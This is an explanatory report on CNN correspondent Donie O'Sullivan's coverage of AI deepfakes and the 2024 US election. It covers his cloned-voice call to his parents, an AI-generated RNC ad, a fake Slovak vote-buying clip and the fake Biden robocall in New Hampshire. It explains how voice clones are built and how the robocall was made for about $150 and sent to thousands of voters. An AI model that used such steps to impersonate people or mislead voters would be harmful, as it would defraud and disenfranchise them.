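# Donie O'Sullivan's Reporting on AI Deepfakes in the 2024 US Election

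## Donie O'Sullivan's work at CNN and the AI demonstrations of 2023

Donie O'Sullivan is an Irish journalist who covers politics and technology for CNN. He joined in 2016 as a producer on its Social Discovery team, which finds and verifies social media material from breaking news. He was one of the reporters who uncovered several Russian government-linked social media campaigns aimed at Americans before the 2016 presidential election, according to *CNN Promotes Donie O'Sullivan to Senior Correspondent* (CNN, 2024). He later covered how social media companies dealt with misinformation and extremism. Before the 2020 election he travelled the US to report on how conspiracy theories influenced voters' attitudes, according to his Poynter profile, *Donie O'Sullivan*. On 6 January 2021 he reported live from outside the US Capitol while a crowd attacked it. CNN made him a senior correspondent in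 July 2024, and he was still reporting for the network in October 2026, when *Donie O'Sullivan Reports in "MAGA Ever After?" for the Whole Story* (CNN, 2026) announced his programme on Donald Trump's supporters.

O'Sullivan covered AI as another source of misinformation. By early 2023, anyone with a web browser could use programs that generate text, pictures or speech. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* later noted that the 2024 presidential election was the first with wide public access to such programs. In spring 2023, O'Sullivan ran two experiments for television. In March he phoned his parents using a synthetic copy of his voice, and in May he showed people outside the White House a political advertisement with AI-generated pictures.

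### Deepfakes and voice clones

A *deepfake* is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Poynter (2023) used much the same definition when it fact-checked a fake video of Ron DeSantis, the Florida governor then running for president. (The owner of the account that posted the clip said a day later that it was only entertainment.) A *voice clone* is a synthetic voice that software builds from recordings of a real person, and its user can make it say anything. A *cheap fake* is made with older techniques that need no AI, such as slowing down real footage, cutting a sentence in half or putting the wrong date on a photograph. The *liar's dividend* is the advantage that a person caught on a genuine recording gains once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, because they can dismiss the recording as one of them.

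*All you need to know about voice spoofing and audio deepfakes*, an explainer from the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, describes how a voice is cloned. Someone first collects recordings of the target, usually from social media or online video. A model then analyses the tone, pitch and rhythm of the speech and reduces them to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that characterises the voice. A speech generator uses the embedding to read a new text in the target's voice. A little audio is enough because the generator has already learned from other speakers how written words turn into sound, and the recordings only have to supply what is particular to the target's voice.

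O'Sullivan gave slightly different figures for how much audio he needed to clone a voice. In his report he said a few minutes. On CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360* (2023) he told Cooper, whose voice he had copied, that a minute or two had been enough and that he could then type the words he wanted the clone to say. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2023 that less than a minute would make a reasonably good clone, for as little as $5 a month. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reproduces his remarks. RTÉ's explainer gives the figure as a few seconds.

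### The call to Ireland

Farid was also the expert beside O'Sullivan in the March demonstration. They filmed it at Berkeley, and CNN ran it on several programmes on 8 and 9 March 2023. O'Sullivan had uploaded recordings of himself and some colleagues to an AI audio service, which cloned his colleagues' voices well. He used a clone of Cooper's voice to introduce the visit to Berkeley, and a clone of the voice of Wolf Blitzer, another CNN anchor, to welcome Farid to "The Situation Room", Blitzer's programme. When he played a clip in which Cooper seemed to call him a rude name, Farid asked whether it was really AI. This exchange is clearest in the transcript of CNN's *Isa Soares Tonight* (2023).

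O'Sullivan's own clone was worse, because the software struggled with his Irish accent. He tried it anyway on the two people likeliest to notice.

The fullest record of the call comes from the *CNN Tonight* edition titled *FAA Is Under Fire After Recent Close Calls Between Planes* (2023). O'Sullivan's mother, Noreen, picked up and greeted the voice as Donie. Speaking through the clone, O'Sullivan told her that he had just finished shooting a story and would be going to the airport in a while. She said there seemed to be a delay on the phone. He asked to say a quick hello to his father, Donal, and played him the same sentence about the airport. Donal took this to mean that he was going back to New York. O'Sullivan then asked whether Kerry, the family's home football team, were playing that weekend, and Donal said they were playing Tyrone on Sunday.

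After that O'Sullivan asked for his mother again and confessed, still using the cloned voice. He asked whether he had sounded different, and Noreen said she had just been telling Sinead that Donie sounded "so American". *Big News On Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an edition of CNN's programme for schools, identified Sinead as his sister when it showed the report again on 31 March. Noreen added that the voice had been a little lower than usual and very serious, as though he had something serious to tell her, and that her heart had been "hopping". Donal said he had thought the voice "very funny", presumably meaning odd. Farid was delighted that the mother thought something was wrong with her son while the father thought everything was fine. CNN's editors apparently moved the confession to the top of the finished piece, so viewers heard Noreen's doubts before the conversation that caused them.

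Accounts differ on how far the clone fooled O'Sullivan's parents. O'Sullivan said in his voice-over that they knew something was off but ultimately still fell for it. The headline of Mediaite's *CNN's Donie O'Sullivan Fakes Out His Own Parents in Creepy Demonstration* omits their suspicion, although the article mentions the "American" voice. The account in the Irish Examiner's *CNN's Donie O'Sullivan tricks parents with AI in hilarious news segment* is slightly inconsistent. Donal is "none the wiser" and Noreen notices only a slight delay, but a few lines later they admit they thought something was up.

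Both parents seem to have noticed that the voice was strange, but as far as the broadcast shows, neither suspected that the caller was not their son. That distinction reconciles most of the evidence. Noreen blamed the lag on the phone and worried that the low, flat tone meant her son had bad news. Her remark to Sinead is better evidence than Donal's, because by her account she made it before anyone had told her about the computer. Donal mentioned the funny voice only afterwards, when it is easy to remember having had doubts.

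The call shows that a cheap tool and a few minutes of audio could imitate O'Sullivan well enough to get through a short phone conversation with his parents, even in an accent the tool handled badly. It doesn't show how often the trick would work. Some conditions favoured the fake. O'Sullivan rang from his own mobile phone, so his parents may have trusted the number, and he knew about the airport and the football, which a stranger would have had to find out. Other conditions worked against it. Julia Chatterley, the host of CNN's *First Move* (2023), pointed out that her own parents put her on loudspeaker and would have caught the sentence he used twice. There was also no comparison call in which the real O'Sullivan rang on a poor line and his parents said afterwards whether he had sounded odd.

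The CNN Tonight team ran another informal test in the studio, where the technology did less well. They had cloned the voice of the host, Alisyn Camerota, and used it to ask her three questions. A panellist thought the first sounded like her but had the wrong delivery, and Camerota found it robotic and a little high. O'Sullivan said the experts he had spoken to listened for those same clues, an unnatural pace and a tinny, robotic sound. He thought the second question had more feeling in it. Camerota said the third didn't sound like her at all. Unlike Noreen and Donal, these listeners knew what they were listening for.

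Estimating how often a fake deceives people takes many more people and something to compare the fake with. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes two survey experiments from autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. In the first, participants read an imitation Facebook feed of real news stories. For some of them, the researchers added an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate in that year's Democratic primary, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text or a skit by an impersonator. The deepfake video had a deception rate of 42% and was no more deceptive than the other kinds of fake news. Deepfakes have improved since 2020, so the figure is dated, but the design still matters because it separates the effect of AI from that of any well-told lie, which a single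 phone call can't do.

Fraud was the most immediate worry in the studio. Jennifer Kingson, an Axios reporter on the CNN Tonight panel, said that criminals were already cloning the voices of chief executives to order money transfers and of grandchildren to beg for help. The Connaught Telegraph's *Son's voice cloned in scam call to mother in Mayo* describes a scam that closely resembled O'Sullivan's call. A woman in the west of Ireland sent €4,000 after a caller she took to be her son asked for money for a new apartment. She told a local councillor, who told the paper, so the claim that AI made the voice is second-hand. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, advises people to distrust the voice and ring the person back on a number they know is that person's.

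O'Sullivan brought in the election only near the end of the report, with a fake Joe Biden asking people to choose between unlimited bacon and video games. He said fake Biden and Trump recordings were going viral, and Farid explained the liar's dividend. In the studio afterwards, O'Sullivan recalled how much real tapes had mattered in past campaigns, such as the *Access Hollywood* recording of Trump that surfaced in 2016. A candidate might now deny such a tape. When he also spoke of "an explosion" in fake audio in March 2023, he meant the number of cloned voices, and his examples were a character from a television drama and Leonardo DiCaprio. He gave no figures, and nobody in the report suggested that a clone had yet changed a voter's mind.

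### The Republican advertisement

Two months later, in *We showed people an AI political ad. Can they tell it's fake?*, O'Sullivan showed a new Republican advertisement to people on the street outside the White House. CNN (2023) broadcast the report, about three and a half minutes long, on *Erin Burnett OutFront* on 2 May.

The Republican National Committee made the advertisement, which Axios' *First look* (2023) reported on 25 April. It was titled "Beat Biden", according to Gizmodo's *Ron DeSantis Unleashes AI Attack Ad Against Trump*, and depicts an imagined aftermath of a Biden victory in 2024. Voices in the style of news bulletins announce that China has invaded Taiwan, that 500 regional banks have closed, that 80,000 migrants have overrun border agents and that officials have shut San Francisco because of crime and fentanyl. AI generated all the pictures. The picture of Biden and Vice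 President Kamala Harris celebrating their victory is a deepfake in the sense above. The pictures of catastrophes are closer to illustration, since they don't attribute words or actions to a particular person.

O'Sullivan did not say how many people he had asked or how he had picked them. Mediaite's *CNN's Donie O'Sullivan Shows RNC Fake Anti-Biden AI Ad To Tourists* calls them tourists, but on air they were unnamed people outside the White House. One man seemed to wonder whether San Francisco really had shut down. Others reacted with surprise when they learned where the pictures came from. O'Sullivan pointed out a tiny disclaimer at the top of the screen saying that AI had made the images, and a man who had missed it joked that he was blind. One woman said she didn't think she would have known if O'Sullivan hadn't told her. Mediaite's write-up says that the people he met had trouble telling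 the fakes from reality, but it leaves out that some of them had known the pictures were fake.

The question in the segment's title also conflates failing to recognize an AI-generated image with being misled about the world. A viewer can fail to notice that a computer drew a picture of tanks and still understand that the advertisement is about an imaginary future, as viewers did with the 1964 Lyndon Johnson spot about nuclear war that O'Sullivan showed for comparison. The woman who would not have known was talking about how the images were made. Only the man puzzled by the claim about San Francisco came close to believing something false about the world, and that claim came from the narration, which anyone could have written without AI.

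Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that tracks misinformation, made a similar distinction in the report. By O'Sullivan's summary, Ahmed thought the advertisement was not dangerous in itself. Ahmed called it a potential "gateway" to worse uses, such as deepfakes of Biden welcoming immigrants or promising to force everyone to take a vaccine. O'Sullivan had already shown in March that anyone with a few minutes of Biden's speech could make the audio for such a fake.

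The report also covered other uses of AI. Tim Boucher, an artist in Canada who also works in online trust and safety, had generated pictures of Vladimir Putin as a hippie and Ronald Reagan surrendering to the Soviets, and said he wanted people to see what the tools could do. O'Sullivan gave an Indian deepfake as a harmless example; it made a politician appear to deliver one address in several languages. Back in the studio, he described campaign uses that do not depend on deceiving anyone about what a candidate said. The head of a voter-data company had told him that campaigns could use AI to find patterns in the hundreds or thousands of facts they hold on each voter, and that ChatGPT might be writing some of their emails.

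House Democrats introduced a bill that same day to require campaigns to disclose the use of AI in their advertisements. Texas already had a law against certain deepfakes in the weeks before an election, though O'Sullivan said it was unclear how enforceable it was. But Farid said that half the views of a post come in its first few minutes, so by the time he has identified a fake, hours or days later, millions of people have already seen it.

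## The warning O'Sullivan and CNN's sources gave in early 2024

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters there received robocalls in which a recording that sounded like Joe Biden discouraged Democrats from voting. In *The deepfake era of US politics is upon us*, published on 24 January, O'Sullivan's CNN colleague Zachary B. Wolf asked him what the calls meant for the rest of the election year. Neither knew yet who had made the recording.

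A week later Curt Devine, O'Sullivan and Sean Lyngaas, in *A fake recording of a candidate saying he'd rigged the election*, reported on a fake that had circulated in Slovakia and asked whether American officials were ready for something similar. In March O'Sullivan discussed the subject again on a panel at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas. The interview is the best guide to his own opinions, since the Slovakia article has three authors and mostly reports what other people told them.

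### Five claims about the campaign

O'Sullivan made five claims to Wolf that the following months could test:

1. Many more cases like the robocall would follow.
2. Fake audio was a greater worry than fake video, which had received most of the attention.
3. Anybody could now make a convincing fake, where a few years earlier it might have taken a state such as Russia or China.
4. Fakes in state and local races would be harder to catch than fakes of Biden or Trump.
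5. Politicians could dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes.

He called the robocall "probably one of the first of many, many, many headlines" of its kind, and thought the country was on the "precipice of an explosion" of AI-made disinformation, if not already in it. He had used "explosion" in March 2023 to describe the number of cloned voices, and now applied it to the campaign. He didn't say how many cases would count as an explosion. In *On the way to deep fake democracy?*, a study of elections and campaigns in 11 countries during 2023, Łabuz and Nehring (2026) cite an estimate that the number of deepfakes posted online tripled that year and the number of audio fakes grew eightfold. They caution that this growth doesn't measure deepfakes' power to affect a vote.

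Experts had given much the same warning four years earlier. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) collects several of those warnings, including law professor Danielle Citron's view that fake video and audio could tip an election. Deepfakes then played no significant role in the 2020 campaign, according to Łabuz and Nehring. O'Sullivan expected 2024 to differ because, he said, powerful AI had been open to everyone since the release of ChatGPT some 14 months earlier. This is the best supported of the five claims because he had tested it himself with the call to his parents, but the test didn't show how many people would bother to make a fake or whether voters would care.

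O'Sullivan was relaying experts' concern about audio. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* gives their reasons more fully. Audio costs less to fake than video, has no face to inspect for glitches, and spreads easily through WhatsApp chats and robocalls. WITNESS, a human rights group that helps journalists analyse suspicious clips, examined six high-impact cases in depth, and four were audio. Six hand-picked cases can't show how common audio fakes are, but the project's manager, Shirin Anlen, also said that her field was less prepared for audio than for video.

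O'Sullivan again said that tapes had been important in past campaigns, and added the example of Mitt Romney's recorded 2012 remark that nearly half of Americans depended on the government. He thought hearing a tape "resonates in a very different way" from reading something. The 2020 Washington University experiments found no advantage for audio over text in deceiving people.

He said fakes could turn up in local races, "all the way to dogcatcher". Far more people would scrutinise a clip of Biden or Trump than one of a county official. His example was a deepfake of a US congressman, whom Fortune (2024) identifies as Rob Wittman, soliciting votes for a presidential candidate in Taiwan. It fitted the point poorly, because that was a national election and people did catch the fake. The claim is also hard to test, because a local fake that nobody notices leaves no record.

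### Denying real recordings

O'Sullivan called the liar's dividend the "most mind-bending, dystopian element" of the subject. He repeated his *Access Hollywood* example to Wolf, saying Trump could now call the tape a deepfake. Poynter (2024) reported that the tape had forced Trump into a rare apology in 2016, and that O'Sullivan said at SXSW he thought this might not happen today.

But Trump apologised and later suggested that the tape was fake anyway, according to Tech Policy Press. A politician therefore doesn't need deepfakes to deny a recording. The spread of deepfakes might make more people believe the denial, but O'Sullivan offered no evidence on whether it does. His other example was Roger Stone, a political operative who supports Trump. Stone denied talking about assassinating members of Congress on a tape that federal authorities were then investigating. O'Sullivan saw this as the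 defence already being used, but the case illustrates the liar's dividend only if the tape is genuine.

O'Sullivan also offered Wolf some reassurance. He said that journalists could consult forensic experts, though he conceded, as Farid had in 2023, that the experts' checks can come too late. He added that developers had built some detection tools and that his mother had sensed something wrong with the cloned voice. He also said that people were becoming more sceptical, and that it was better to discuss the technology in January than to discover it in September or October.

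Growing scepticism could also make the denials he feared more believable. Just before the SXSW panel, the Associated Press withdrew a photograph of Kate Middleton, the Princess of Wales, after people noticed irregularities in it. The royal family had shared the picture, and many people assumed that AI had altered it. Poynter found it encouraging that so many users rushed to debunk the image themselves, but the same readiness to suspect AI would help a politician who wanted to disown a real tape.

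O'Sullivan answered "Everything" when asked on the panel what Americans should worry about before the election, which Poynter took as half a joke. He doubted that the AI companies' rules against election disinformation were enough, because a company can have a policy without acting on it. Bernadette Tuazon, CNN's director of photography, gave the panel's most concrete scenario, in which a mother in Michigan with two jobs hears rumours of violence at her polling place and stays at home. An AI-generated picture might strengthen such a rumour, but so could an old photograph with a false caption.

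### The fake recording in Slovakia

The most serious example behind the warning came from Slovakia. Robert Fico's party, Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won the parliamentary election on 30 September 2023 with almost 23% of the vote. Michal Šimečka's pro-Western party, Progressive Slovakia, came second with just under 18%. Two days before the election, a clip appeared in which Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist, seemed to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority. It lasted a little over two minutes and played cloned voices over still photographs. In a separate fake, Šimečka seemed to plan to raise the price of beer. Savoia, of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, says the far-right party Republika posted it.

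The International Press Institute (IPI) worked with the German newspaper taz to reconstruct how the vote-buying clip spread. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, posted it on Telegram at 12:05 on 28 September. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at about 3:00. Tódová's newspaper, Denník N, called it a hoax at 3:58, the police warned about it at 4:41, and the news agency AFP published a longer analysis that evening.

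GIJN argues that Slovakia's 48-hour ban on election coverage left journalists little chance to rebut the fake. The timeline suggests a quicker response than GIJN implies, but it doesn't show whether the corrections reached the people who had heard the clip. In *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, Kőváry Sólymos (2023) found about 13,000 views on Harabin's channel and 50,000 through Marček's posts. An AFP fact-checker put the total above 100,000. Daniel Milo, who had run the interior ministry's centre against disinformation, gave CNN an estimate of hundreds of thousands of people.

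Milo also complained that TikTok and YouTube deleted copies, while Facebook deleted some, labelled others and left the rest alone. Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia* (2023) notes that the manipulated-media rules of Meta, Facebook's owner, covered only video. This supports O'Sullivan's point that people had prepared for the wrong medium.

### Whether the clip changed the result

Devine and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain how many votes the audio had swayed, but their opening paragraphs move straight from the viral recordings to Šimečka's defeat. Šimečka told them there was no way to know whether the clip had changed the outcome, but that it "probably had some effect". Other outlets were less careful. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated that the fake "swung" the election, and GIJN stated that it "helped swing" it.

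Much of the suspicion came from the exit polls, which had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) reply in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. The gap between the exit polls and the count also can't measure the clip's effect, because exit polls question people who have already voted. Anyone the clip had persuaded two days earlier should have shown up in them as a Fico voter.

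Polls from before the vote are more useful. According to Łabuz and Nehring, most had Smer winning, and Progressive Slovakia's support did not fall significantly in the last days. Tomáš Valášek, Progressive Slovakia's vice-president, told The Times in *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) that the party's own analysis showed it doing better among late deciders. His doubt about the fake's effect is more persuasive because his party lost and had reason to blame it.

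The result also has ordinary explanations. Haughton, Cutts and Rybář (2025), in *A Narrow Path to Victory*, used a survey from the days after the election and found that Fico's messages about strong leadership, combined with policies aimed at particular groups, had a receptive audience. De Nadal and Jančárik point to sympathy for Russia and very low trust in institutions. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed stories about election manipulation.

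That distrust still allows for an effect on turnout. Veronika Hincová Frankovská, of the fact-checking group Demagog SK, suggested to The Times that the clips might have brought Šimečka's opponents out to vote without changing anyone's mind. Afifi argues for the same mechanism in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* but concedes that the analysis is speculative. A small shift could have mattered because Fico needed coalition partners, and one of them had to clear the threshold for seats in parliament. Nobody has shown that such a shift happened, and the polls make it unlikely that the clip produced Smer's five-point lead.

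### Whether Russia was behind it

Milo told CNN that he believed, "in my professional capacity", that the clip was part of a wider Russian influence campaign. He pointed to the pro-Russian politicians who had shared it early and to a statement Russia's foreign intelligence service issued the same day. In it, the service accused the US of trying to secure victory for Progressive Slovakia through blackmail and bribery. Milo had been more guarded in autumn 2023, when, according to Kőváry Sólymos, he said he could not yet prove a connection. He gave CNN no new evidence that would prove one.

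Janis Sarts, who directed a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, also noticed that the statement and the clip told a similar story. But he said no known evidence showed the fake originated in Russia.

Russia's state news agency carried the intelligence statement at 11:43 Moscow time, or 10:43 in Bratislava. (IPI's timeline gives 9:43, but its main text gives 10:43, which fits the one-hour time difference in September.) The clip's metadata put its creation at 10:04. If those times are right, its maker did not copy the agency's report. Advance coordination would explain the timing, but so would coincidence, because Slovak parties had already been campaigning on fears of a rigged vote.

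Harabin had forwarded the clip from a hidden Telegram account called "Gabika Ha", and it was traced no further. IPI reports that a prosecutor declined to investigate in January 2024, but according to Women Press Freedom, an investigation was under way by March and Tódová had testified. Pro-Russian politicians in Slovakia spread the fake, but none of these inquiries established who made it.

### Chicago and the state election offices

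The American case that Devine and colleagues examined most closely came from the Chicago mayoral race. In February 2023, an account called "Chicago Lakefront News" posted a clip of Paul Vallas, a moderate Democratic candidate. A voice almost identical to his recalled a time when police officers would kill 17 or 18 civilians in a career and nobody would bat an eye. His campaign denounced the clip as fake, but it drew thousands of views before it was deleted.

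Vallas won the first round and lost the runoff to Brandon Johnson. When CNN asked whether the deepfake had made him lose, he said no, then called it "a factor in a close election". He offered no evidence of lost votes, and a few thousand views is a small audience in a city the size of Chicago. The case supports O'Sullivan's claim about who could make fakes, since this one was made without visible state backing. It is mixed evidence on local fakes, because the campaign caught this one but Vallas expected never to learn who had made it.

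CNN also asked election officials in all 50 states how they were preparing. Thirty-three replied, and most described general programmes against misinformation or cyber threats. Fewer than half of the 33 cited training, policies or programmes specific to deepfakes. New Mexico planned exercises with local officials, while Idaho had taken no specific action. The survey is a rough measure of readiness, because 17 states did not answer and a general programme might work against deepfakes too.

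V.S. Subrahmanian, a Northwestern University professor who studies AI and security, told CNN that the country was "woefully underprepared". The survey lends that judgement some support. He also described a hypothetical scenario in which hostile states spread fake audio through social media and messaging services.

A senior US official, whom CNN did not name, described contingency planning for a foreign government's use of AI against the election. The official particularly feared a deepfake of a secretary of state, the officer who runs elections in many states, talking about the results or the polling. The official said the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security could speak out faster about a fake if they knew a foreign actor was behind it. National security officials would hesitate if the maker might be American, because they might seem to be influencing the election or restricting speech.

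## The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of phones in the state received a recorded call that sounded like Joe Biden. The voice said Republicans had been pushing Democrats and nonpartisan voters to take part in the Republican primary. "What a bunch of malarkey", it added, using one of Biden's favourite words. It told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", saying that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again.

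People who vote in a primary can vote again in November, so they don't need to save their vote. The recording never explicitly said that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November, but prosecutors and federal regulators both took it to mean that.

The Democratic National Committee had put South Carolina first in the 2024 primary calendar, but New Hampshire law required New Hampshire to vote first. Sherman (2024) explained in *Fake Joe Biden robocall in New Hampshire tells Democrats not to vote* that the state went ahead without Biden's name on the ballot. His supporters were asking people to write it in.

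Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party and the treasurer of a political committee behind the write-in effort, was one of those supporters. The robocalls showed her mobile number as the caller's, a trick called *spoofing*. They ended with a message, not in Biden's voice, giving the same number for people to call if they wanted no more calls. Sullivan was out to dinner when she noticed ten missed calls. She told Keith, in *New Hampshire investigates a robocall that was made to sound like Biden*, that she called one of the numbers back and a "very nice woman" said she had gotten a call from Joe Biden.

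Sullivan complained to the state attorney general, John Formella, on Monday morning. Formella's office announced an investigation the same day and told voters to disregard the message. Party officials emailed supporters and alerted news outlets, according to CyberScoop's *New Hampshire robocall kicks off era of AI-enabled election disinformation* (2024). The state issued its correction before the polls opened, without the hesitation CNN's unnamed official expected from federal agencies when a fake might have been made by an American.

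The official count is 9,581 calls, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone and broadcasting regulator, set out its investigation. Most news reports said only that there were "thousands." The last call went out at 7:12 p.m., less than an hour after the first complaint reached Sullivan. The count includes all calls placed, even those to answering machines, so fewer than 9,581 people may have listened to the message.

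### Who solved the case

Very little of this was public when Wolf interviewed O'Sullivan that week. O'Sullivan said only that AI had most likely made the audio. Wolf assumed that somebody wanted to reduce the write-in vote for Biden, but added that they didn't know if that was true. Neither gave the number of calls.

NBC News had obtained the recording by 22 January. On 6 February, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office announced in its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) that investigators had traced the calls to two Texas companies, Life Corporation and Lingo Telecom. The public still did not know who had ordered them.

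NBC News and the Associated Press named that person on 23 February. In NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024), Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, said he had made the audio for Steve Kramer, a Democratic political consultant. Carpenter backed this up with text messages, call logs and payment records. CNN interviewed him the same day, in a report carried by KRDO. Hadas Gold was the correspondent when CNN returned to the robocall on *Erin Burnett Outfront* (2024), two weeks before the November election. O'Sullivan commented on the story in his interview with Wolf, but other people broke it.

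Kramer had been working for Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging Biden for the nomination. JURIST's headline, *New Hampshire AI robocall imitating President Joe Biden traced to Dean Phillips presidential campaign*, overstates the evidence. Kramer's job was to get Phillips onto ballots in other states. He said the campaign knew nothing about the calls, and Phillips said he was disgusted.

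### A voice for $150

Kramer wrote the script himself and put "malarkey" in it because he thought Biden's catchphrase would get people's attention. He emailed it to Carpenter at 8:57 on the Saturday morning. Carpenter typed it into ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service, and sent back two versions at 10:13. He told NBC the job took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him*. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 through Venmo, a payment app.

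Carpenter told the Associated Press, "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it." He said he had thought that Kramer worked for Biden and that the recording was a test of whether the campaign could save Biden a trip to the studio. He had already cloned Senator Lindsey Graham's voice for Kramer.

The rest of the operation had little to do with AI. Kramer asked a firm called Voice Broadcasting to robocall around 25,000 numbers on a Sunday night and sent it a list of likely Democratic voters. He found Sullivan's number in her committee's federal filings. Voice Broadcasting placed the calls with Life's equipment, and Lingo carried many of them onto the telephone network. Kramer estimated that he had spent about $500 altogether.

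This largely confirms O'Sullivan's claim about who could make a convincing fake, since a freelancer with a web browser made this one in a morning. AI let anybody fake the voice cheaply, but reaching thousands of chosen voters still took someone like Kramer, who had decades of campaign experience and knew where to get a voter list and whom to pay to call the numbers. Campaign operatives had also played dirty tricks by phone long before voice clones. In 2002, when Sullivan was party chair, Republican operatives jammed her party's phone lines during a close Senate race, and four people were convicted or pleaded guilty over it.

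### Kramer's claim that it was a warning

Kramer admitted responsibility three days after Carpenter named him. He told Ramer (2024), in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*, that he had wanted to send a "wake-up call" about AI, not to influence the primary. He said he had worried since 2022 that campaigns would misuse the technology, and had made a New Year's resolution to do something about the lack of rules. He chose the Sunday before the vote because people who normally ignore politics would be paying attention. He estimated that his $500 had bought $5 million worth of news coverage.

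Kramer's choice of Sullivan's number is the best evidence for this story. Someone who wanted the trick to go unnoticed would probably not have sent puzzled voters to a former party chair who was running Biden's write-in effort. Kramer told investigators that he picked her partly for her media contacts, and because he knew she "would blow it up".

Kramer's behaviour afterwards is harder to explain. When the story broke on Monday, he texted Carpenter a link with the message "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter said that Kramer then told him to delete their emails and assured him that nobody could trace the call. Kramer said he had always meant to speak up after South Carolina's primary in late February, but Carpenter went to NBC just before the primary, so nobody can check whether he would have. Kramer told investigators that he wanted a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer one, which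 would help a publicity stunt as much as a voter-suppression scheme.

The FCC concluded that Kramer intended to defraud voters and deprive them of their vote. It had interviewed him, but he never filed a defence against the proposed fine. On this evidence, he probably wanted both to gain publicity and to deceive voters. The recording did not disclose that it was fake, although a demonstration could have used an invented politician or ended with an explanation.

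### The FCC ruling and the fines

On 8 February 2024, before anyone had publicly named Kramer, the FCC unanimously confirmed that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", covers voices generated by AI. The ruling is narrower than Ramer's statement that the FCC had outlawed such robocalls. The Act generally requires a caller to get the recipient's consent first, so a campaign may still use an AI voice to call people who have agreed to it.

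The rule was still in force in late October 2026. That August, the conservative group Club for Growth had asked the FCC to let it call mobile phones using AI voices without consent before the midterm elections. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

The FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer in May 2024 and adopted it on 26 September. It fined him under the Truth in Caller ID Act, rather than its ruling on AI, because he had displayed Sullivan's number in order to deceive. He could have faced the same charge if an impressionist had read the script from the same false number. The commission charged $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total, partly because the calls faked the president's voice.

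Lingo faced a proposed fine of $2 million. On 21 August 2024 it settled for $1 million and agreed to check more carefully who its customers were and whether the phone numbers they displayed were genuine.

### The trial and the civil judgment

New Hampshire brought 26 criminal charges against Kramer in May 2024. By the time the trial opened in Laconia on 5 June 2025, there were 22: 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. Prosecutors called the robocall an attack on the integrity of the primary. The defence replied that the vote was only a straw poll, not a real primary, because the national party had not sanctioned it. Litterst reports in *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial of man accused* that Kramer's lawyers called New Hampshire's secretary of state to testify on this point. They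 also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the race there.

Kramer testified that the call was going to be his "one good deed this year". On 13 June the jury acquitted him on every count. Ramer wrote in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, which is a guess about their reasons. The verdict only weakly supports Kramer's claim that he meant the call as a wake-up call, because the jury could have accepted the straw-poll argument without believing his account of his motives.

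Kramer lost a federal lawsuit that the League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, had filed with three voters in March 2024. Voice Broadcasting and Life settled, and acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters. Kramer never appeared. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), issued on 17 October, a magistrate judge advised ruling against him. His acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims fell under different laws with a lower standard of proof. On 21 November the court ordered him to pay each of the three voters $7,500 and barred him from running similar calls anywhere in the country.

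The judgment is a weak precedent, though the League called it a "critical precedent". Kramer had not defended himself, so the court took the complaint's factual allegations as true. It also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, a point on which other courts disagree. Kramer told reporters that he would not pay the voters and had also refused to pay the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

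### Whether the call kept anyone at home

There is no evidence that the robocall kept anyone from voting. The three voters who sued all realised that the caller was not Biden, and they all voted. They are a poor sample, since people who sue over a fake are presumably better than most at spotting one. The woman who told Kathy Sullivan that Biden had called her may have believed it, but Sullivan said she wasn't a Biden supporter, and nobody reported whether she voted. CyberScoop suggested that the voice's monotone, robotic delivery might not have fooled people who had listened to Biden for decades.

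Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. That is a bad argument, because Biden could have won easily and still lost some votes to the robocall. The small number of calls, at most 9,581, is a better reason to doubt a large effect. The news coverage that followed must also have reached some of the people called with the correction.

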